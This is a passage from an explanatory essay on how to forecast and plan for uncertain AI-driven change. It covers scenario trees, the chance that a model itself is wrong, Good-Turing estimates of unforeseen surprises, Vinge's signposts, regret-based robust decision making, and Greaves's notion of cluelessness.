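- 5 per cent that wages will fall sharply otherwise

The chance of widespread use is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent, so the chance of a sharp fall in wages is

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 15.5 per cent.

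The tree also shows which estimates matter most. If the chance that such machines will exist rises from 60 to 90 per cent, the final answer rises only to about 21 per cent. If the chance that widespread use would cut wages rises from 40 to 80 per cent, the answer rises to 27.5 per cent. Learning about the effect on wages would therefore be more useful here than learning when the machines will arrive.

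Forecasters have mostly studied when new machines will arrive. In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an ability first exists, when it is used in ordinary products and work, and when it measurably affects society. They found that most methods forecast the first and few forecast the other two. Computer scientists tend to predict abilities while economists tend to predict effects, so someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Sarma and colleagues report that nobody has a model with tested numbers for how technical ability leads to social change. They note that their review is not systematic, but the gap they describe matches the historical record, in which people predicted machines better than the machines' effects.

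Even when people know what a tool can do, they can misjudge how useful it will be. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Newer tools may well help much more. But since programmers can be wrong about whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work, any forecast of how a much more capable machine would affect everybody's wages should have a wide range.

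Scenario trees can also mislead by making an incomplete list of outcomes look complete. In the example, widespread use has only one branch, although wages might depend on whether one government or many companies controlled the machines. Adding branches helps, but each new branch needs its own estimate, and people may have no evidence for many of them.

Forecasters need to be particularly careful when a forecast depends on what people choose to do. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how outcomes would change under different investments or policies, because a minister who knows that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still doesn't know whether she can prevent it. But suppose forecasters expect high unemployment in any year when the government introduces generous wage insurance. They may expect this only because governments introduce such insurance when unemployment is already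 rising. A minister who thought they were predicting the policy's effect might reject a policy that helps. She needs to ask what would happen if she introduced it under present conditions.

### Allowing for a wrong model

A forecast also depends on whether the model behind it is right. The philosopher Toby Ord, together with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, explained how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If E is an event and M is the claim that the model is sound, then

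P(E) = P(E|M)P(M) + P(E|not M)P(not M).

Suppose a model gives a disaster a probability of 0.1 per cent. The model has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and the chance of the disaster is 5 per cent if it is. The total is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0059,

or 0.59 per cent, nearly six times the model's figure. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so improving the calculation inside the model would hardly change the answer.

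Such errors can affect even careful work by experts. When the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, the bomb's designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons but got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, and more precise arithmetic would not have corrected that mistake.

The formula matters most when a model gives a probability very close to zero or one. Roodman's preferred estimate of the chance that growth never becomes explosive is about 10⁻⁶⁹. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and explosive growth has a 50 per cent chance in that case, the chance of no explosion is about 5 per cent. It would still be about 5 per cent if the model's figure were 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, so a forecaster learns hardly anything more from 10⁻⁶⁹ than that no explosion is very unlikely if the model is right.

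It is difficult to estimate the chance of an event if the model is wrong, because a model can fail in countless ways. In the disaster example, changing this chance from 0.1 to 50 per cent raises the total chance from 0.1 to about 5.1 per cent. Davidson's "ignorance perspective" is a rough way to think about explosive growth without trusting any detailed model. Growth has sped up greatly over history and nobody fully understands why, so the chance that it will speed up again should not be close to zero. This reasoning does not give a number, but it is a reason not to assume that the chance is zero if the model is wrong.

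A capability jump makes an economic model more likely to fail, because the patterns it relies on may stop holding. A forecaster who gives the model a 10 per cent chance of failing over an ordinary decade should probably give it a much higher chance of failing over a decade that includes a jump.

### Possibilities nobody has listed

A forecaster who reserves some probability for "something else" still has to decide how much, and what to do if she later learns what it is. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson call it *awareness growth* when someone learns of a possibility they had not considered, and ask how that person's other beliefs should change.

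A simple rule is to keep the old possibilities in the same proportion. Suppose the merchant of 1750 thinks new towns are 60 per cent likely to grow up mainly beside rivers and 40 per cent likely to grow up mainly beside coal mines. If he reserves a fifth of the probability for something else, the figures become 48 and 32 per cent, still a ratio of three to two. Under this rule, the ratio should stay the same even after he learns what the "something else" might be.

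Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule does not always hold, and the merchant's case suggests why. Suppose he thinks of railways for the first time. This gives him a new possibility, towns at railway junctions, but he also sees that trains could carry coal far from the mines, which makes it less important for towns to be near the mines. The new idea has changed the relative odds of the possibilities he already had. So even a forecaster who reserves the right amount of probability for the unknown may be wrong about everything else on the list.

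One way to decide how much to reserve uses a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. (Good later wrote about the intelligence explosion.) The *Good-Turing estimate* puts the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind at the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Suppose a historian lists 20 past surprises, and 12 of them were each the only one of their kind. The estimate is then

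12/20 = 60 per cent.

To see why this works, we can remove one surprise from the list at random and try to predict it from the other 19. There is a 60 per cent chance that it is one of the 12, in which case nothing like it remains on the list and it would have seemed completely new.

The 60 per cent applies only if there is a surprise. If the forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some surprise will shape the outcome, she should reserve about 30 per cent for kinds of surprise nobody has seen. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the historian merges "new disease" and "new crop pest" into "biological shock", two kinds seen once each become one kind seen twice, and the estimate falls from 60 to 50 per cent.

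A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes future surprises will come from the same source as past ones, which is doubtful after a capability jump. A society with new kinds of mind might produce many more kinds of surprise, or it might become very uniform and produce few. The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning against reserving only 1 or 2 per cent for unknown possibilities out of habit. It also doesn't show whether those possibilities are good or bad, or what anyone could do about them.

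### Watching for signposts

Once a forecaster has a starting probability, she can adjust it as new evidence arrives. A *signpost* is an early observation that is more likely under one view of the future than under another. Vinge thought the world beyond his horizon was largely unknowable, but he still named signs that people could watch for as it approached. These appear in Vinge (1993) and in Vinge's 1998 replies to his critics:

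- Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and would eventually cause lasting unemployment that workers could not escape by moving to another industry.
- Ideas would spread faster. In the 1960s, he thought, radical ideas took decades to become familiar, but by 1993 they seemed to need only about eighteen months.
- The most productive research groups would not suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers.
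- The builders of very large computer systems would turn to unpredictable, biological methods, until the most powerful systems were best described in terms used for animals.

He also described signs that a singularity was not coming. In 1993 he suggested that computer hardware might stop improving early in the 21st century because nobody could automate enough of its design. In 1998 he imagined a law under which software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same small amount. Large projects would then keep failing however fast computers became. He thought some would fail in any case, so changes in how people wrote software would be more informative than the failures.

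The fourth sign has partly appeared. Engineers now train the most powerful AI systems on huge amounts of data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and often have to test the finished systems to learn what they can do. Lasting mass unemployment had not appeared by early 2026, when Sarma and colleagues found that AI's overall economic effects were not yet visible in statistics. Vinge suspected that the faster spread of ideas might just reflect his ageing imagination.

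A sign's value depends on how much more likely it is under one view than another. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30 per cent chance of a sharp break, and sees a sign that is three times as likely if a break is coming as if it isn't. Her initial odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by three gives about 1.29, which is a probability of

1.29/(1 + 1.29) ≈ 56 per cent.

A second sign of the same strength would raise this to 79 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. If both signs come from the same improvement in language models, the forecaster may be counting one fact twice. Useful trained systems might arrive even if change stays gradual, which would make their arrival much weaker evidence than a ratio of three implies.

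Failing to see a sign is evidence too. If the sign had a 60 per cent chance of appearing before a break and a 20 per cent chance otherwise, its absence would lower the forecaster's estimate of a break from 30 per cent to about 18. Before she looks, she should write down these probabilities and a date by which the sign should have appeared, since it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever happened was the expected sign. Vinge did not give his signs such probabilities, so people with opposite views can each claim that the signs support them.

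Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against thresholds that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. People struggled to specify the important thresholds in advance and disagreed afterward about what each achievement meant. Scheduled reviews of the evidence may therefore work better than automatic responses, as long as they are frequent enough. An annual review would be of little use if a jump unfolded within months.

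### Choosing a plan without a trusted forecast

People often have to act before they can agree on a forecast. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed a method called *robust decision making*. Analysts use computers to test many plans in a large number of possible futures, instead of choosing the best plan for the most likely one. They look for the conditions in which a promising plan fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again.

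Suppose, for example, that a government has three plans for its workforce. One assumes that existing patterns will continue, one assumes a sharp break, and one is flexible. The table shows the value of each plan in each future. A plan's *regret* is how much worse it does than the best plan for the future that occurs.

| Plan | Value if patterns continue | Value if they break | Regret if they continue | Regret if they break | Largest regret |
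|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume continuity | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Assume a break | 4 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Stay flexible | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The flexible plan is never the best, but it is always within 2 points of the best. A government that wants to limit its largest regret would choose it without having to estimate the probability of a break.

The same table shows how accurate a forecast would need to be. If the government wants the highest average value, the flexible plan is best whenever the chance of a break is between about 22 and 67 per cent. The forecaster in the signpost example raised her estimate from 30 to 56 per cent, but even that large change would not alter her advice. Two ministers could also agree on the plan if one put the chance of a break at 25 per cent and the other at 65 per cent. They would need a better forecast only if the true chance might be below about 22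 per cent or above about 67 per cent.

One weakness of choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret is that adding a plan nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose someone adds a reckless plan worth 20 if patterns continue and −20 if they break. This raises the best possible value under continuity from 10 to 20. The flexible plan's maximum regret becomes 12, while that of the plan that assumes continuity is 10. A government following the rule would therefore switch to the plan that assumes continuity. The result also depends on which futures are in the table, and the flexible plan might be disastrous in one that nobody listed.

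A flexible plan means spending on things that would be useful in many futures. Sarma and colleagues recommend building up the government's technical expertise, its ability to test AI systems, and forums where countries can coordinate. They would base security policy on what AI systems can do, because a dangerous ability can matter before anyone sells it. Governments could base help for workers on measured changes in jobs and wages, but they would have to prepare the money and the laws years in advance.

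They also admit that preparation has drawbacks. The mere possibility of a catastrophe can seem to justify almost any expense, and badly designed rules can block useful research or protect large companies from smaller rivals. If AGI arrived within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

### When nobody can tell which plan is better

The regret table assumes that people can at least estimate how good each plan would be in each future. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves questions whether they always can. She distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about an action's distant effects.

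She calls it *simple cluelessness* when people have no reason to expect the unknown effects to be good rather than bad. Helping a stranger across a road might slightly delay him, changing when his next child is conceived and so who is born. That child might become a tyrant or a great doctor, but so might the child who would otherwise have been born. The helper can reasonably treat these possibilities as cancelling out.

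*Complex cluelessness* is harder because we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, but no clear way to weigh them. Suppose a government trains hundreds of experts to test powerful AI systems. They might prevent a disaster by finding a dangerous flaw, or they might speed up a race between countries by showing that the systems are extremely valuable. These effects don't cancel out just because both are uncertain, and one could be far larger. Reasonable people might disagree about whether the plan's value under a break is 9 or −9.

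Even under cluelessness, some actions can be better than others, because a government may know more about some effects than others. For example, publishing test results in a form that other researchers can check might do harm in fewer plausible ways than building a more powerful system. But robust decision making cannot solve the problem by testing plans against more futures if nobody can say what would count as success in those futures.

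### What to prepare now and what to leave for later

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force people to make many important decisions in quick succession. Their examples include how to control new weapons, how to prevent AI-assisted dictatorship, who may claim resources in space, and how to treat digital minds that might deserve moral consideration.

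People could postpone some of these decisions until they have better AI advisers. If a question about the distant future can wait ten years, and AI systems will by then understand it much better than anyone does today, early work on it may be wasted. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot leave everything to future AI, because they will have to make some decisions before they have trustworthy advice, and some early choices will be hard to reverse. For instance, a group that has already used AI to seize power may have no interest in good advice about how to share it.

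Faster change also gives people less time to respond. If a hundred years of progress happened in ten, a law that took three years to pass would arrive after thirty years' worth of new technology. Governments could agree in advance who may make emergency decisions and how courts or legislatures can overturn them. They could do this without knowing which emergency will come, as cities do when they train firefighters.

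MacAskill and Moorhouse's way of sorting decisions still depends on a forecast, because someone has to judge whether good AI advice will arrive before a decision becomes irreversible. Judging which will happen first may be easier than predicting when either will happen. In many cases, expecting the advice too early is a worse mistake than expecting it too late, because people may have to live with a bad decision permanently if the advice arrives too late to help. People who expect it too late may waste some money and effort on preparation.
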